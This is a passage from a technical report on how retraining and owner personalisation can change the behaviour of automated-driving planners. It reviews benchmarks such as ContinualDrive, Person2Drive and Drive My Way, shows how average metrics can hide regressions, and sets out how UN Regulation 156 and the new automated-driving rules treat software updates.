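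No method measurably improved on the starting version in the core suite. Li and colleagues calculated 96 confidence intervals for the final change in closed-loop results, covering 24 runs, two measures and two kinds of simulated traffic, and none lay wholly above zero. With 56 scenarios, the test could reliably detect only changes in driving score of at least about 0.17 for PlanTF and 0.14 for Diffusion Planner, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Li and colleagues therefore tested the final versions from the main runs on 630 scenarios from the trained groups. Every one scored below its starting version, including Diffusion Planner with replay, which scored 0.820 compared with 0.851 at the start.

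Training on the groups one at a time explains much of the loss, but not why the score did not improve. When Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned PlanTF on all seven groups mixed together, it scored 0.480 instead of 0.258, which was still below its original 0.528.

### One damaging update

Most of the adapter-trained Diffusion Planner's collapse came from training on a single group, standing still in traffic. In the main run, where this group came last, training on it increased the planner's average path error on the other six groups by 8.2 metres. Its position at the end does not explain the increase, which was larger when the group came first (9.3 metres) or fourth (9.9 metres).

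Training on a further group largely undid the harm. In reverse order, the adapter-trained planner ended with a driving score of 0.776, compared with 0.318 in the main run. A manufacturer that tested only the final version from the reverse sequence would find a fairly good planner. But if it had sent each version to customers as it was finished, their cars would have driven with the collapsed version until the next update.

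Replay removed almost all of this damage when the group came last, but gave no protection when the group came first, because the memory was still empty. None of the four methods stored any of the planners' original training data. A manufacturer that has kept this data could replay it from the first update, so replay may work better in practice than these results suggest.

With replay, Diffusion Planner kept its path error low on the trained groups, but its error on the high-speed group, which was missing from the memory, rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. Much of that increase appeared after the first update, when a technical change in how Li and colleagues handled the weights may also have contributed.

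### How the usual tests missed the loss

Developers often test a planner in open loop. They give it a recorded scene, have it plan a path and measure the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in simulation, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

The two kinds of test disagreed about PlanTF. In 6 of its 12 core runs, the open-loop error was lower after retraining than before, which suggests a better planner. The closed-loop results were worse in all 12. Full fine-tuning in reverse order, for example, reduced the path error from 3.56 to 3.37 metres while the driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.364. A company that released every update with a lower path error would have released six worse planners. (Some of the closed-loop drops were small enough to be chance, taken one at a time.)

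This can happen because an average distance gives little weight to brief but important moments. A planner may track the human path more closely along kilometres of straight road and still clip a kerb at one junction. A collapse in performance is easier to see in open-loop error. For example, the adapter-trained Diffusion Planner's error rose from 3.0 to 11.2 metres in the main run.

The usual measure of forgetting, backward transfer (BWT), has a different weakness in that it doesn't compare the retrained planner with the version already on the road. BWT is each group's score at the end of all training minus its score just after the planner trained on that group. It therefore misses any loss already present when training on that group ends and detects only later losses.

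Li and colleagues connect it to the comparison that matters for a vehicle in service:

Δ_fin = Δ_end + (6/7) BWT

Δ_fin is the difference between the final version and the starting version, averaged over the seven groups. Δ_end is the average difference from the starting version when each group is measured just after the planner has trained on it. The total change equals the change up to the end of training on each group plus the change afterwards. BWT is multiplied by 6/7 because no training follows the seventh group, so BWT averages over only six groups while the other two terms average over seven.

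For the 12 PlanTF runs together, Δ_end was −0.130 and BWT was −0.007. The formula gives a total change of −0.136, which matches the reported −0.135 apart from rounding. Anyone who looked only at BWT would conclude that the planner had forgotten almost nothing, even though its driving score had fallen by about a quarter.

A planner can do worse on a group immediately after training on it. Earlier updates may already have damaged its driving there, and the training rewards it for producing a path like the recorded one, which does not guarantee better driving. In the main runs, the first update alone caused between 44% and 93% of PlanTF's decline in performance by the end of each lesson.

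An average near zero can also hide many changes. Across the 12 PlanTF runs, the comparisons used to calculate BWT contain 116 scenarios that went from pass to fail after their lesson and 117 that went from fail to pass. The totals almost cancel, as in the earlier hard-braking example, but a passenger in one of the 116 would have experienced a new failure.

### How far the benchmark reaches

ContinualDrive simulates updates to a deployed car, without training any car on the road or using data from a fleet in service. Li and colleagues arranged existing logs into groups, so the scenes do not appear in the order a real fleet would have encountered them. They trained the starting version of PlanTF themselves, and it had never been used in a customer's car.

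The groups' names can also mislead. In five of the seven, fewer than 5% of the training samples have the scenario label that the group is named after. For the pick-up and drop-off group, the planner is trained only on car parks, but most of the test scenes show vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers. A poor result there shows that the car-park training transferred badly, not that the planner failed to learn from it.

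The training was also demanding, with 20 passes through each group's data. Li and colleagues kept the last version without checking whether an earlier one drove better, whereas a careful manufacturer would test several candidates and reject the bad ones. The benchmark therefore shows how fine-tuning can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often a manufacturer would release a bad version.

### Retraining that helped

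Other results from 2026 suggest the opposite. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used recordings from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A human supervised the system and took over when necessary, so it is a driver-assistance system in the terms used here. Three of the researchers, including Ren, also worked on ContinualDrive.

Each takeover produced a recording of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after, and Ren and colleagues had 11,162 usable recordings. Because drivers sometimes take over too late or for no good reason, the researchers did not want the model simply to copy them. They created alternative paths, some by moving the driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier, and trained a second network to rank them. An alternative replaced the recorded path only in the last six seconds before a takeover, and only when it scored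 clearly higher. The researchers then fine-tuned the parts of the model that propose and select paths, and froze the rest.

The updated model succeeded in 81.60% of 587 simulated scenes, compared with 70.87% for the deployed version. Success rates rose in all five categories of scene. In one scene, the deployed model braked too gently and hit a pedestrian, while the updated model braked earlier and harder and stopped in time.

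Simply imitating the recordings also raised overall success, to 75.30%, but it made two categories worse. When another vehicle cut in, success fell from 86.94% to 84.90%, or five fewer scenes out of 245. Success in passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic fell by one scene.

These results do not show how much the model forgot. The gain from 70.87% to 81.60% is a net gain of 63 successful scenes, which could be 63 new passes and no losses, or 90 new passes and 27 losses. Ren and colleagues do not report the split. The test scenes also came from takeover recordings, which over-represent situations that the deployed version handled badly. They would also have to run both versions through scenes that never led to a takeover to find out whether ordinary driving got worse.

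*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) tackled the build-up of errors described in the previous section, which begins when one mistake takes a car into unfamiliar scenes. A camera-based model drove in a simulator built from real recordings. At each position it reached, a second policy chose the next action and the model trained on that choice, so it could practise recovering from its own mistakes. The second policy had learned by trial and error in a simpler simulator, and it had the exact map and the positions of all road users.

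On 441 scenes held back from training, the average score rose from 26.5% to 41.8% for the model LTFv6 and from 3.9% to 37.1% for VaVAM. A scene scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the recorded route. Both models started with low scores and had not trained on the simulator's images before, so part of the gain came from adapting to those images. VaVAM reached 25.2% when trained only to imitate human driving re-rendered in the simulator.

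LTFv6 responded very differently to the same imitation training. Its open-loop error fell from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, but its closed-loop score worsened from 26.5% to 12.8%. Li and colleagues found the same mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results with PlanTF in a different simulator.

Even the successful version of LTFv6 caused a collision in 23.4% of scenes, up from 10.2%, although it left the road about half as often as before and its total score improved a great deal. Da Col and colleagues explain that the updated model drives further before anything goes wrong, and that the distance between collisions is about the same. Still, anyone relying on old evidence about collisions per trip would badly underestimate how often the updated model causes them.

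The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes research on further training of driving models as being at an early stage. Outside checks are also difficult. *Lao Siji* (2026), which applies closed-loop training to the driver-assistance software openpilot, notes that OPTED and two similar projects had not released runnable code and weights by the time *Lao Siji* was submitted.

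Differences in training may explain part of the conflict with ContinualDrive. Ren and colleagues trained on their data twice with a peak step size of 0.00001, while Li and colleagues trained on each group 20 times with a peak ten times larger. As the following-gap example showed, fewer and smaller steps do less damage to old skills. The data also differed, since takeover recordings and simulated mistakes concentrate on situations the model itself got into, whereas ContinualDrive's planners learned from ordinary logs of expert driving. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train copies of one planner with each combination of training settings and data, then count the scenarios each copy used to pass and now fails.

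## How an owner's wishes reach the driving policy

In the cases so far, the manufacturer changed the software to fix a fault or add a skill. An owner may want changes too, for reasons that have little to do with how well the car drives. Someone who is late for work wants a faster trip, and someone who gets carsick wants a smoother one. Others may want to avoid parking fees or have the car protect their children before anyone else. All these wishes can change what the car does, but some do so without changing the decision policy.

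### Avoiding the parking fee

Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, modelled what privately owned self-driving cars would do in San Francisco while they waited for their owners. Leonid Bershidsky described the model in *Beware of cars with minds of their own*, a 2019 column on TechCentral. An empty car could go home, wait in a cheaper district, move between free short-stay spaces or keep driving. In the model, cruising was the cheapest choice for 40% of trips to the city centre.

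Cruising costs less per hour when the car moves slowly. At 14 km/h, the average speed in the city's evening rush hour in 2017, it would cost $1.98 an hour, and in a near-standstill only $0.29. Eight hours would cost about $16 or about $2.30, compared with the $47 Bershidsky gives for eight hours' parking in central Sydney. The cheapest plan is to look for a traffic jam, and fewer than 4,000 cars doing this could slow some streets to about 1.6 km/h. At that speed, people in ordinary cars and buses would also need more than half an hour to travel one kilometre.

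An owner's wishes don't have to cause drift. The driving task does not include choosing the destination or route, so a car that circles the block all day can follow its approved policy at every junction. The owner has changed the car's exposure by making it spend far more hours in dense traffic. The policy changes only if the car also drives differently, for example by crawling along a clear street to save electricity.

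### Protecting the people inside

A car that puts its own passengers first needs a different policy from one that treats everyone alike. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) used six online surveys, each with 182 to 451 participants, to ask people in the United States which kind of car they would want. The surveys were about crashes in which a car must kill either its passenger or people on the road.

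In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but only 23% of participants in another survey approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. Support for self-sacrificing cars was also weaker when people considered which car to buy. Participants in a third survey imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers and 19 for a car that minimises deaths.

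People surveyed also did not want the law to require cars to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues found that respondents' median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a rule and 59 without it. The researchers warn that the rule could increase deaths overall by delaying a safer technology. If self-driving cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the rule prevented ten more, a one-year delay would cancel out 100 years of the rule's benefits.

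These surveys are weak evidence of what owners will do. The researchers paid participants 25 cents each through an online work platform to answer questions about a car that none of them could buy, and the researchers say that opinion may shift. In every scenario, the outcome of each manoeuvre was also certain. The researchers asked people which car they would buy, not whether they would alter a car that an authority had already approved.

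### Who should choose the setting?

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that lets the passenger choose whose lives the car favours. The altruistic setting favours people outside the car, the egoistic setting favours its passengers, and the impartial setting is between them. In a continuous version, the passenger's life has weight *x* and the life of someone outside has weight 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the course with the lower result.

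In their example, *x* is 0.6. Swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and driving straight on would kill someone outside with probability 0.9. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for driving on, so the car swerves. If the probability of killing the person outside falls to 0.7, the weighted risk of driving on falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course. An impartial car, with *x* at 0.5, would still swerve.

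With *p* for the danger to the passenger and *q* for the danger to the person outside, the car drives on whenever

x > q / (p + q)

Turning the knob from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the manoeuvre when *q* is 0.7, because this threshold is then about 0.58, but not when *q* is 0.9, because the threshold is then about 0.64. The setting would therefore look harmless in a test that included only the more dangerous scene, where *q* is 0.9.

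Contissa and colleagues contrast their idea with Gogoll and Müller's view that every car should have the same mandatory setting. Gogoll and Müller argue that personal settings would produce results nobody wants, and that minimising harm is in society's considered interest even if a car must sometimes sacrifice its own driver.

Letting each person choose how their car acts in a crash could raise everyone's risk of dying. Suppose an unavoidable crash involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and each of the eleven people is equally likely to be the passenger. Each person's chance of dying is 10 in 11 if every car protects its passenger, but 1 in 11 if every car minimises deaths. Yet whatever the other cars do, each person can slightly lower their own risk by setting their car to protect its passenger, because this saves them when they are the passenger. If all eleven reason this way, each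 faces the 10 in 11 risk.

That supports a mandatory setting, but only if people still buy the cars, which surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues give some reason to doubt. Later papers disagree. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) defends a mixture of personal and mandatory settings, while *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither kind.

### From a wish to a shorter gap

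Crashes with a choice of victims are rare, but a car has to balance its passengers' interests against other people's safety every time it follows another vehicle. Suppose its planner chooses the following gap *g*, in seconds, that minimises the cost

C(g) = a·g + b/g

Here *a* is the weight on lost time and *b* is the weight on the risk of a crash. A longer gap increases the time cost and reduces the risk. The total is lowest where the derivative, a − b/g², equals zero, which gives

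g = √(b/a)

If *b* is four times *a*, the best gap is 2.0 seconds. If an owner in a hurry doubles the weight on time, the best gap falls to √2, or about 1.41 seconds. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car then follows at about 42 metres instead of 60. In the previous section, the gap shrank as a side effect of training on merging, but here it shrinks because the car is doing what its owner asked.

Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so halving *b* has the same effect as doubling *a*. If half the expected harm falls on people outside the car, an owner who chooses a setting that ignores them halves the weight on risk, and the gap is again 1.41 seconds. Someone watching from the roadside could not tell whether the owner was in a hurry or indifferent to other people.

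By itself, following 18 metres closer gets the car to its destination only 0.6 seconds earlier. A larger time saving has to come from something else, such as fewer drivers cutting in ahead, or a general preference for speed that also makes the car overtake more often.

An overall score may hardly show the change. With the original weights, *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the score is 4.00 for the 2.0-second gap and 4.24 for the 1.41-second gap, an increase of only 6%. The risk term alone, however, rises from 2.00 to 2.83, or by 41%.

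A wish for comfort can have a similar effect, because a planner with a heavy penalty on hard braking may brake too gently in an emergency. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 32 metres to stop if it slows at 3 m/s², but only about 14 metres at 7 m/s². In ordinary traffic the gentler car may well be safer, since it has to start braking earlier. But if a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, it can't stop in time.

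### Who bears the added risk

Suppose the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s² on a wet motorway. The self-driving car behind it reacts after half a second, but its tyres let it brake at only 5 m/s². If it started 60 metres behind, it stops with about 11 metres to spare, but if it started 42 metres behind, it hits the stationary vehicle at roughly 29 km/h.

The people in front may be injured in that crash, although they did not choose the setting and gained nothing from it. The owner shares the danger, which gives some reason for restraint, but has much less to fear physically when the person at risk is a pedestrian or cyclist. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser discuss this problem in *When Engineering Meets Economics* as moral hazard, an incentive to behave recklessly because one does not bear the full risk or cost.

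Insurance could shift part of the cost of a crash back to the owner. Contissa and colleagues expect that a passenger who chose to put others at greater risk would pay a higher premium. The insurer would need to know which setting the car used, and the premium would go toward compensating victims but would not prevent the crash.

### Four ways to change how a car drives

An owner's preference can reach the car through a menu, a demonstration, a learning system or another developer's software. Many of the systems on sale are driver assistance systems.

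| Channel | What the owner does | What changes in the car | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving profile | Chooses from a menu | A setting that the policy uses | On sale in driver-assistance systems |
| Taught manoeuvre | Demonstrates it once | A stored path | On sale as driver assistance |
| Learned personalisation | Supplies driving data or describes their habits | The network's weights or a stored user profile | Research, mostly in simulation |
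| Third-party software | Installs it | The whole policy | Available for driver assistance |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system with several driving profiles. In October 2025 Tesla added one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. NHTSA asked the company for more information and noted that the human driver was still fully responsible for driving. An ADS with the same profile would have no supervising driver to slow it down, so the manufacturer's evidence would have to cover the profile itself, as in Case D.

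Profiles are the easiest channel to test because there are only a few of them. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) studied a research version with three profiles: aggressive, normal and conservative. They labelled nearly 30,000 scenarios from real driving in Singapore and the United States with one of the three, then gave several planning networks the label as an additional input.

The researchers also tested their best network with one style forced on every scene. On the benchmark's collision measure, where 100 is perfect, it scored 97.38 when set to aggressive and 98.23 when set to conservative. The shortfall from a perfect score was almost 50% larger in the aggressive setting. The original network, which had no style input, scored 96.66. Adding the profiles therefore improved the score even in the aggressive setting, but by less than in the conservative one.

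The test probably understates the effect on other people. Hao and colleagues used a simulation in which the surrounding traffic does not react, so a car that cuts in sharply never forces anyone to brake. Their overall score also uses different limits for different styles, allowing 20% more acceleration and jolting in scenes labelled aggressive, 20% less in scenes labelled conservative, and a different minimum time to collision. This is reasonable for measuring whether a car matches the requested style, but a safety assessor would need to hold every profile to the same limits.

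The manoeuvres that drivers teach their cars usually involve parking. With memory parking, the driver parks once while the car records the path, and the car repeats it later under the driver's supervision. The car doesn't record the reason for the path, so if the driver swung wide to avoid a rubbish bin, it may swing wide every time. It must also rely on its ordinary sensors to notice a bicycle that wasn't there during the recording. The manufacturer can limit the harm from a badly chosen path by keeping the car to walking pace and restricting the function to one place.

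Third-party driver-assistance software, such as openpilot, changes the driving policy most, because it replaces the manufacturer's decisions about steering and speed. An owner may install it for smoother steering or for functions the manufacturer doesn't offer, but must keep supervising the car. As in Case E, the manufacturer's evidence does not apply to the new software. The new developer's tests may not apply to the owner's car either, if the developer ran them on a car model with different brakes or sensors.

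### Fifty personal drivers

Learned personalisation lets a car copy driving habits that aren't options in its settings menu. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark called Person2Drive to study this in *Driving Like Yourself*. Fifty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive four one-kilometre routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. They drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice, so the researchers could separate each person's habits from the chance events of a single trip.

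Dong and colleagues considered measurements of driving style such as how often someone changes lanes and how sharply they accelerate, and summarised each person's style with the ten that varied most between drivers. A small network learned to estimate these ten numbers from a path. The researchers then fine-tuned a driving model for each person, rewarding it when the numbers for its planned paths came closer to the person's own.

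They retrained only the trajectory head, the last part of the network, which produces the car's path. They froze the rest, so it processes an image of a pedestrian exactly as before, but the car can respond to the pedestrian differently.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more like their drivers, raising the average similarity score from 0.665 to 0.680 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the same scale, two sets of drives by one person scored 0.941, and drives by two different people scored 0.681. If these figures are comparable, a personalised model was about as similar to its own driver as two different people are to each other. The match improved for 42 of the 50 drivers on one route and 38 on another.

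However, people did notice a difference. In a separate comparison with 50 participants, 76% preferred the personalised model on one route and 72% on the other.

The safety results depend on which measure one looks at:

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person2Drive | Driving score | 58.22 | 70.13 |
| Person2Drive | Success rate | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Bench2Drive (harder scenarios) | Driving score | 54.91 | 55.69 |
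| Bench2Drive (harder scenarios) | Success rate | 13.27% | 15.45% |

On the Person2Drive routes, the driving score rose by almost 12 points while the success rate fell from 98.9% to 98.4%. Dong and colleagues call that fall negligible. It could easily be chance, since reliably detecting a difference that small would take more than 8,000 independent runs of each version. But if the fall is real, failures rose from 11 to 16 per 1,000 runs, an increase of 45%.

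A model that succeeds on nearly every route but scores only 58 out of 100 must lose many points for behaviour that does not count as failure. Personalisation seems to have reduced that behaviour, which is an improvement, but the higher score does not show whether serious failures became rarer.

Both measures improved on the harder scenarios. The personalised version still failed about 85% of them, so it was far below the standard an authority would expect of an ADS. A change to the trajectory head could reduce performance much more in a system good enough for approval.

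### Drive My Way

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) personalises a car without training a separate network for each owner. Thirty people answered a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual trips, then drove twenty scenarios in CARLA. The researchers trained one encoder on the questionnaires and another on the driving, so that the two produce similar lists of numbers for the same person. The driving model receives the owner's list as an extra input. It also accepts instructions in ordinary language, such as "I'm late for work".

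In this design, two cars with identical weights can drive differently because their owners' stored profiles differ. A rerun would need the profile, as with any other stored memory, and the owner's instruction.

The model calculates a base action and adds a personal adjustment to speed and steering:

a = a_base + a_Δ

Adding an adjustment to a safe base action can make the result unsafe, for example if the base action brakes just hard enough and the adjustment adds speed. Wang and colleagues also retrained the part of the model that produces the base action, so even with the adjustment at zero, their car might not drive like the model they started from.

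To teach the driving model to follow instructions, the researchers rewarded it for safety, efficiency and comfort. A language model proposed how to weight these rewards for each combination of instruction and scene, and experts reviewed the weights. An aggressive instruction gave efficiency more weight, much like doubling *a* in the following-gap example. It also lowered the minimum time to collision that the car had to maintain to earn its safety reward, so the owner's request changed what counted as safe during training.

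The researchers tested the result on Bench2Drive and ended each run at the first collision. SimLingo is the model they started from.

| Model and instruction | Driving score | Success rate | Average speed | Average distance to vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo, aggressive | 78.56 | 65.83% | 7.66 m/s | 26.0 m |
| SimLingo, conservative | 78.18 | 65.56% | 7.21 m/s | 29.1 m |
| Drive My Way, aggressive | 79.50 | 67.36% | 7.72 m/s | 26.4 m |
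| Drive My Way, neutral | 82.03 | 70.95% | 6.34 m/s | 27.6 m |
| Drive My Way, conservative | 82.72 | 71.56% | 6.18 m/s | 30.1 m |

Switching Drive My Way from conservative to aggressive made it 25% faster and raised its failure rate from 28.4% to 32.6%. This is a loss of safety if the manufacturer had approval for the conservative setting. But the aggressive setting did slightly better than SimLingo, so a manufacturer that had approval for SimLingo could present it as an improvement.

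Speed alone does not explain the higher failure rate. Wang and colleagues also trained a version whose reward weights stayed the same for every instruction. Under the aggressive instruction, it drove at 7.86 m/s, slightly faster than the version with adjustable weights, and succeeded on 70.97% of routes. But it did not distinguish clearly between the styles, which the adjustable weights were meant to do.

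In the user study, ten people compared recordings of a driver with the model's imitation and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. Imitations of two drivers from the training data received average ratings of 8.7 and 8.3. Imitations of two new drivers, for whom the model had only profiles, received 7.8 and 8.0. An earlier personalisation method scored between 3.5 and 6.2 for the same four drivers.

Five people also watched video clips and rated how well the car followed instructions and how comfortable, efficient and safe its driving seemed. They preferred Drive My Way to SimLingo in every style. These are small groups, and a clip that looks safe doesn't show the rare situation in which a short gap causes a crash, so the ratings are better evidence that people can recognise a driving style than that the style is safe.

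### What an average can hide

*Drive My Way* shows that one instruction can affect models of different drivers unevenly. Wang and colleagues gave the aggressive instruction to models of four drivers in emergency-braking scenarios, and the models' driving scores fell by about 4 points on average. Three lost less than 2 points, while the first driver's model fell from 95.10 to 84.02.

That driver already had the fastest style of the four. The instruction raised the average speed from 8.06 to 9.58 m/s and shortened the average distance to the vehicle ahead from 18.9 to 17.1 metres. Dividing distance by speed gives a rough time gap of 2.3 seconds before and 1.8 seconds after. A long-term habit and a momentary wish may each be acceptable alone but dangerous together. However, there were only three test routes for each type of scenario, so one bad run could account for the whole drop.

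A fleet average can hide a dangerous car in the same way. Suppose 50 personalised cars make 100 trips each, and 98.4% of all the trips succeed, leaving 80 failures. Each car might fail once or twice, or 49 cars might fail once each and the last one 31 times. The average is the same, but in the second case one owner's car fails on almost a third of its trips.

Testing each of the 50 personalised versions separately would be very expensive. If each needed 300,000 trips without a serious failure, as in the first section's example, the total would be 15 million trips.

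A manufacturer could instead limit how far personalisation can go and test the extremes. If only the following gap can be adjusted, that might mean testing the shortest and longest gaps allowed. Ten style measurements, each either high or low, already give 1,024 combinations, and the worst behaviour may lie somewhere between those extremes. A firm limit that applies whatever the owner prefers, such as a minimum following gap, is much easier to check, but it protects only against the dangers that the engineers thought to limit.

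### Have owners retrained an approved vehicle?

Nobody appears to have documented an owner retraining an approved ADS. The studies above took place in simulation, and the products that owners can already adjust or replace are mainly driver-assistance systems.

The closest real vehicle is a research prototype at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fridman (2018), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describes a car that learns from one particular driver and changes how it chooses between possible paths. He wanted this to begin with the first drive, after which the car would be "no longer like any other instance of it in the world". The human driver remains responsible, so in this report's terms the prototype is a driver-assistance system. It was also developed by researchers rather than by a customer who had bought an approved car.

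Cases may be rare for practical reasons. Waymo's robotaxis belong to a fleet, and their passengers have no access to the software. A private owner who wanted to retrain an ADS would need access to the network, suitable recordings and considerable computing power. Wang and colleagues trained their full model on eight professional graphics processors, although retraining only a trajectory head would take less computing power.

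Some owners may have tried to retrain an approved car even though no cases are documented, since someone who altered one would have little reason to publicise it. But an owner doesn't need to retrain anything if the manufacturer builds a learning function into the car. The owner then supplies the preference, perhaps just by driving or filling in a questionnaire, and the manufacturer decides how far the car may follow it.

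## What approval rules say about software that changes

A manufacturer that changes the software in an approved car has to decide whether the approval still covers the car. In countries that use type approval, the main rules for that decision are in Regulation No. 156, which the UN (2021) brought into force in January 2021. It applies to vehicles that accept software updates, including cars, lorries, tractors and trailers. Most of its requirements concern how the manufacturer manages updates, and none defines good driving.

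### One update, step by step

In Case B, the manufacturer retrains its software on snow recordings and sends the result to every car. Long before this update, it needed a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures by which it checks, records and delivers updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority that issues it can check at any time that the manufacturer still meets the requirements. If the certificate expires, the approvals of existing vehicle types remain valid.

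The authority therefore examines the procedures in advance, and the manufacturer itself then applies them to each update. For the snow update, the manufacturer must first identify every software version in the approved system, along with a checksum or similar value that reveals whether the data has been altered. It must also find out which other systems depend on the part it is changing, and check that the update suits the last known hardware and software of each target car.

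In the next step, which matters most for drift, the manufacturer must assess whether the update changes any parameter that defines an approved system, or adds, alters or enables a function that was missing or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle. As part of this, it must consider whether the old test results still cover the modified car.

If the update does affect the approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority that granted it. The authority may accept that the modified vehicle still complies, or it may first require a new test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. An extension adds the modified version to the existing approval, while a larger change may need a new approval. Regulation 156 sets out this procedure for changes to the update process, and UN regulations on particular vehicle systems usually follow the same pattern.

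The manufacturer must also tell the car's user what the update is for and which functions it changes. If an over-the-air installation fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The rule on failed installations would not help if a retrained network installed correctly but drove worse.

The manufacturer keeps a record of each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval for it, and confirmation that the software passed its checks. Authorities can inspect these records, but Regulation 156 does not require their approval for each update.

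### When do old test results stop counting?

The manufacturer could argue that the snow update changed no function if the declared operational design domain already included snow, because the car still drives itself on the same roads, at the same speeds and in the same weather. A stricter assessor would reply that a different network drove the earlier town trips, so they are no longer evidence of how the updated car behaves, even in town.

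Li and colleagues' retraining experiments support the stricter reading. After full fine-tuning, the planner PlanTF failed 19 scenarios it had previously passed, although a list of its functions would not have changed. Regulation 156 sets no threshold, such as a number of changed test outcomes, at which old results no longer apply to a vehicle.

Carmakers have endorsed the stricter reading in principle. At a UN meeting in September 2022, the expert from OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, agreed that each new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment (UNECE, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The regulation's text is less demanding because it lets the manufacturer first assess whether an update affects the approval.

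A draft resolution that the forum considered in 2023 used a softer test. According to UNECE's summary, AI updates should not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. PlanTF's 19 lost scenarios would surely count as significant. Diffusion Planner lost only one scenario after training with adapters and replay, which an authority could reasonably call insignificant, even though the car might previously have stopped for a pedestrian in that scenario.

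### One number for different software

Regulation 156 also provides for the RXSWIN, an identification number for approved software, where X stands for the number of the relevant regulation. For example, the lane-keeping system that Regulation 157 covers has an R157SWIN. One number can represent several programs on several computers. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare the car with its approval.

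The manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only when a software change leads to an extension or a new approval. If it decides that the snow update does not affect the approval, cars with the old network and cars with the retrained one can carry the same number. The RXSWIN therefore does not guard against a wrong decision.

The manufacturer can still tell the two networks apart because it must keep an auditable register of the software versions and checksums for each number, before and after every update. An authority that requests the register can see that the network has changed, but not how the driving has changed, because the checksum changes whether the manufacturer alters a single weight or replaces the entire network.

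The details are under revision. UNECE's *UN R156*, a paper on interpreting a newer version of the regulation, covers updates to cars already registered. The manufacturer would need an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during such an update, unless it plans no updates for that system. The paper also proposes dropping the duty to declare each software version change separately, on the grounds that manufacturers now declare versions elsewhere in the approval paperwork. In September 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

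Type-approval law governs whether a manufacturer may build new cars with the snow update, but whether a customer's existing car may stay on the road after receiving it depends on national registration law. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, called on countries to harmonise their laws so that registered cars could receive updates that affect their approval. Otherwise, an authority could extend the approval while some countries where the cars are registered had no procedure for accepting the change.

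### New rules for automated driving

Regulation 156 covers updates to any vehicle software. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted rules specifically for automated driving systems in two votes. The Korea Herald reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty took part in the first, on Regulation No. 185, and voted for it unanimously. In the other, thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same requirements to a 1998 treaty as Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

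Neither text applied to cars on the road immediately. Under the United Nations notice, countries have six months, until 30 January 2027, to object to Regulation 185, though some reports gave the period as one month. Unless too many countries object, the regulation will enter into force on the day it counts as adopted. The working party's secretary, François Guichard, also expects this in January.

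Global Technical Regulation 26 takes effect only through national law. China has published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative told the working party that the country's rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

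Both UN texts require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, which covers how the company identifies risks, makes safety decisions and checks its own work. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) also requires the manufacturer to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to document a safety case. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their safety. The vehicles must record and store data relevant to safety.

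If the manufacturer sent out the snow update under these rules, an auditor of the safety management system could ask who approved the release and whether anyone had the power to stop it. The safety case would have to support claims about how the retrained version drives in town as well as in snow. Monitoring would then show whether the cars performed on the road as claimed.

These rules rely on the safety case more than on fixed tests. This suits retrained networks because an authority can ask about any behaviour that retraining might have changed, even if no standard test covers it. But two authorities might accept different amounts of evidence for the same update, and under the 1958 treaty a car approved in one country can be sold in the others. The forum's guidance document, whose latest version is dated 13 November 2026, should reduce such differences. UNECE says an earlier draft explains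 the requirements without adding new ones.

UNECE's summaries of the two texts mention no special procedure for owner settings or for learning after the vehicle is sold, though the full texts could include one.

The forum's experts plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to UNECE. In October 2026 Japan proposed that they consider requirements for end-to-end systems. Japan is concerned, among other things, that it is hard to see why such a system made a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. These difficulties would also make it harder to assess what a round of retraining had changed.

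### Does an approved car learn on the road?

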